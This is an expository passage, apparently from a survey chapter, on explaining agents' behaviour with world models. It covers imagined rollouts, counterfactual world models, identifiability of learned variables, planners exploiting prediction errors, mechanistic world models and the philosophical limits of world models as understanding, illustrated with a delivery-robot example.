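A simpler way to explain an agent's behaviour is to show what it predicts will happen next. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021), an early example, trained a recurrent network to predict the next observation from the current observation and action. The robot's policy could then run inside this model to generate a sequence of states and actions without further input from the environment.

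In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations*, Wenninghoff (2024) built a prototype on DreamerV3. The world model predicts the next state, the policy chooses an action in that state, and these steps repeat until the model predicts that the agent has reached its goal. A developer can watch the pictures to see where the agent is heading.

The imagined pictures were only 64 pixels square and not sharp. More seriously, the imagined world did not persist. If the agent walked in a circle in its imagination, the place it returned to had changed. This fits DreamerV3's mixed results on hidden objects, and it limits what the agent could explain about a child it can't see. The prototype shows that the pictures are possible but not that they help, and Wenninghoff planned a user study with reinforcement learning experts. He also mentions that such explanations might create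 false confidence, which the project did not plan to investigate.

Calling these pictures the agent's plan can also be misleading, because an agent may act without simulating anything. The pictures then show where its policy would lead if the world model is right, which is useful to know, but the agent didn't choose its action by considering that future.

An imagined future also doesn't answer a true counterfactual question. Suppose the child runs out in front of the van one second after the robot stops, and the bystander asks what would have happened if the robot had driven on. An ordinary world model goes back to the earlier moment and predicts an 8% chance of a collision, because it averages over everything the child might do, even though we now know that she ran. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that to use that fact, the system must first infer the hidden factors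 behind what it observed.

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains counterfactual world models, which take what happened as a reference and predict the outcome of another action under the same random events. In the robot example, the model would keep the child's run and change only the braking. This can be easier to learn than ordinary prediction when the environment is hard to predict but the effects of the agent's actions are not. Kim and colleagues use the method during training to separate good actions from good luck. They report that it improves learning, but they don't report better explanations for people. The method also requires knowing what the action affects. If the child ran because the robot had stopped, the model shouldn't keep her run when it changes the braking.

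### What data can settle about a world model

Two world models can fit the same data equally well but describe the world differently. Kori and Russo therefore ask what the data can determine about each part separately, and under what conditions.

Some differences are harmless. One model might store the child in slot 1 and the van in slot 2, and another might do the reverse. If the rest of each model follows that model's own order, both make the same predictions and decisions.

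Differences in the numbers that describe the state matter more for explanation. Earlier mathematical results guarantee recovery of these numbers only up to an affine transformation, which can mix, rescale and shift them. Suppose one model stores the robot's distance d and speed s, and another stores d + s and d − s. Both contain the same information, but an explanation that cites d + s refers to a mixture of distance and speed. Under stronger assumptions about how the data are distributed, only the numbers' order, scale and zero point remain undetermined. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, differ in scale and zero point. Someone still has to work out which quantity each number represents.

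As with the lamp and the children, observations alone generally don't determine the direction of every causal arrow. They determine only a Markov equivalence class, a group of graphs with the same connections, whatever their direction, and the same places where two causes with no arrow between them share an effect. Yu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by drawing arrows only from one moment to the next, since later events can't cause earlier ones. They also assume that the variables at the later moment don't affect each other directly.

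Predicting the effects of actions requires more conditions. Every action must have some chance of occurring in each relevant situation. In Build-Marine, the arrow from workers to money was missing because the agent explored too little. The recorded actions must also be random, or the model's state must include every common cause of the action and its outcome. As an example of a hidden common cause, suppose human drivers brake when they hear a child shout, but the recordings have no sound. Braking will then be more common in dangerous scenes, and a world model trained on the recordings may predict that braking increases the risk.

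Finally, the parts must be consistent with each other. If one part swaps the child and the van, the part that scores outcomes must do the same, or the robot will protect the van. Kori and Russo argue that when all the parts match in this way, two models lead to corresponding decisions even if their internal numbers differ. They assume that no relevant common cause is missing, and they leave environments that the agent can only partly see, such as the street with the hidden child, to future work.

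### Planning on a wrong prediction

A world model with clear variable names can still make wrong predictions, and planning can make those mistakes more harmful. A planner searches for the action with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick actions whose risks the model underestimates. Suppose a robot can take any of 20 routes, each with a 2% risk of an accident. The model predicts the risk correctly for 19 of them but predicts no risk for the last, because its recordings of that street contained no children. The planner will choose that route, even though the model's average error across all 20 is only 0.1 percentage points.

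The explanation "this route had the lowest predicted risk" would accurately state why the robot chose the route, but it would be misleading about the actual risk on the street. The survey *World Models* notes that these methods succeed only if the model captures what matters for the decision and policy training is robust to the model's errors.

An advantage of a separate world model is that engineers can compare its predictions with what happens. If children keep appearing on a street it predicted would be safe, the fault is in the prediction, not in the search or the penalty for accidents. With a network that maps images directly to steering, engineers would first have to find out whether it contained such a prediction at all.

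### Building models from mechanisms

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) propose making world models more explanatory by building them from reusable mechanisms. They argue that developers can't simply extract an explanatory structure from a finished network and should encourage it during training. Their evidence includes the network that predicted planetary orbits without learning Newton's law, and studies of models trained on data from single cells, whose attention patterns reflected which genes were active together rather than which genes regulate others.

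But they also report successful extraction. Sparse autoencoders found features in a protein model that correspond to known binding sites and structural motifs. The evidence therefore supports the claim that ordinary training is unreliable, but not the stronger claim that extraction can't work.

The proposed mechanistic world model has three parts. Variables describe the state of a system. Mechanisms are general rules about types of variable, such as how a velocity changes a position. Bindings specify which variables each mechanism applies to in a particular case. The delivery robot could have one mechanism for things that keep moving when out of sight, and bind it to a child behind a van or a cyclist behind a bus. An engineer who found a mistake in that mechanism could correct it for both cases.

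Training would minimise

Σₑ L_pred(e) + Ω_p + Ω_c

where L_pred(e) is the prediction error in environment e, Ω_p penalises complicated variables and mechanisms, and Ω_c encourages the model to reuse mechanisms across environments. This should favour a small set of rules that covers many situations, which Posner and colleagues take to be the mark of a good scientific explanation.

Posner and colleagues describe the design as interpretable by construction, but the types of variable would emerge in training without names. People would have to work out which one was velocity, and the training data might not fully separate velocity from something else. No existing system has the full design. None of the ten partial systems they compare discovers variables, mechanisms and the structure connecting them at once. They also accept that larger predictive models might eventually develop some of these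 properties without special design.

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) calls its system an explanatory world model, although the system looks backward and doesn't predict how the environment will change. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads a record of what an agent did, selects the earlier events that best explain the outcome, and gives each one a weight. The system then moves the agent's reward back to those events in proportion to their weights. If an achievement earned 1 point and the model gave two earlier actions weights of 0.6 and 0.2, they would receive 0.75 and 0.25 points.

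This helped agents learn when rewards came late. In the longest version of Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, agents earned about twice as much reward as with a competing method that also uses a language model. In an offline test of a commercial recommendation system, the method tripled the starting model's recall, the share of relevant items found. These results suggest that the explanations identify useful events, but they don't measure whether people understand the agent better. An explanation could improve learning without being faithful to the agent, since the language model explains the outcome from its own general knowledge and never inspects the agent's network.

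### Dominoes, proofs and Bohr's atom

Even a correct world model may leave out what people need in order to understand. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) questions whether representing objects, their states and the rules by which they change amounts to human-like understanding. The paper does not cover video generators or the 3D scene models of companies such as World Labs, which are also called "world models".

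The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagines a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in the input section and knocks over the first. One stretch of dominoes falls only if the computer finds a divisor, and in this case it stays up. A world model that tracks each domino can trace this to the neighbouring dominoes, which didn't fall either, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime.

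The second example is mathematical proof. A system could represent a proof as a series of states and check every step without grasping why the steps come in that order. Many mathematicians can easily verify Don Zagier's one-sentence proof about primes that are the sum of two squares, but struggle to see why it works.

One reply is that a world model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi object that if states can contain any abstraction, the theory can accommodate every counterexample and no longer explains much. Their objection is fair against a general theory of understanding, but it is weaker against a claim about one system, because researchers can test whether a particular network represents primality and uses it. Someone who understands primes also knows at once that 642 dominoes will give the other result, while a model that only tracks dominoes has to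 simulate them all.

A causal explanation can be accurate but too detailed to be useful. For example, a causal chain that listed every change in the delivery robot's wheel speed could hide the fact that the robot was avoiding a child. Yu and colleagues' six variables worked partly because people had already chosen a useful level of detail.

The third example is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory that electrons can occupy only certain orbits and jump between them. Someone could picture the jumps perfectly without knowing that Bohr introduced them to explain why atoms emit light only at particular frequencies. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi argue that such a person doesn't understand the theory as a solution to a problem.

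The robot's world model has a similar gap. It can show that the robot stopped because a collision loses 100 points and a second of waiting loses 1, but not why the developers chose those numbers. They may have compared accident records, or tried several values until the robot stopped blocking traffic. Even a better model of the street won't include their reason unless someone records it, as Swartout did for the digitalis rules.
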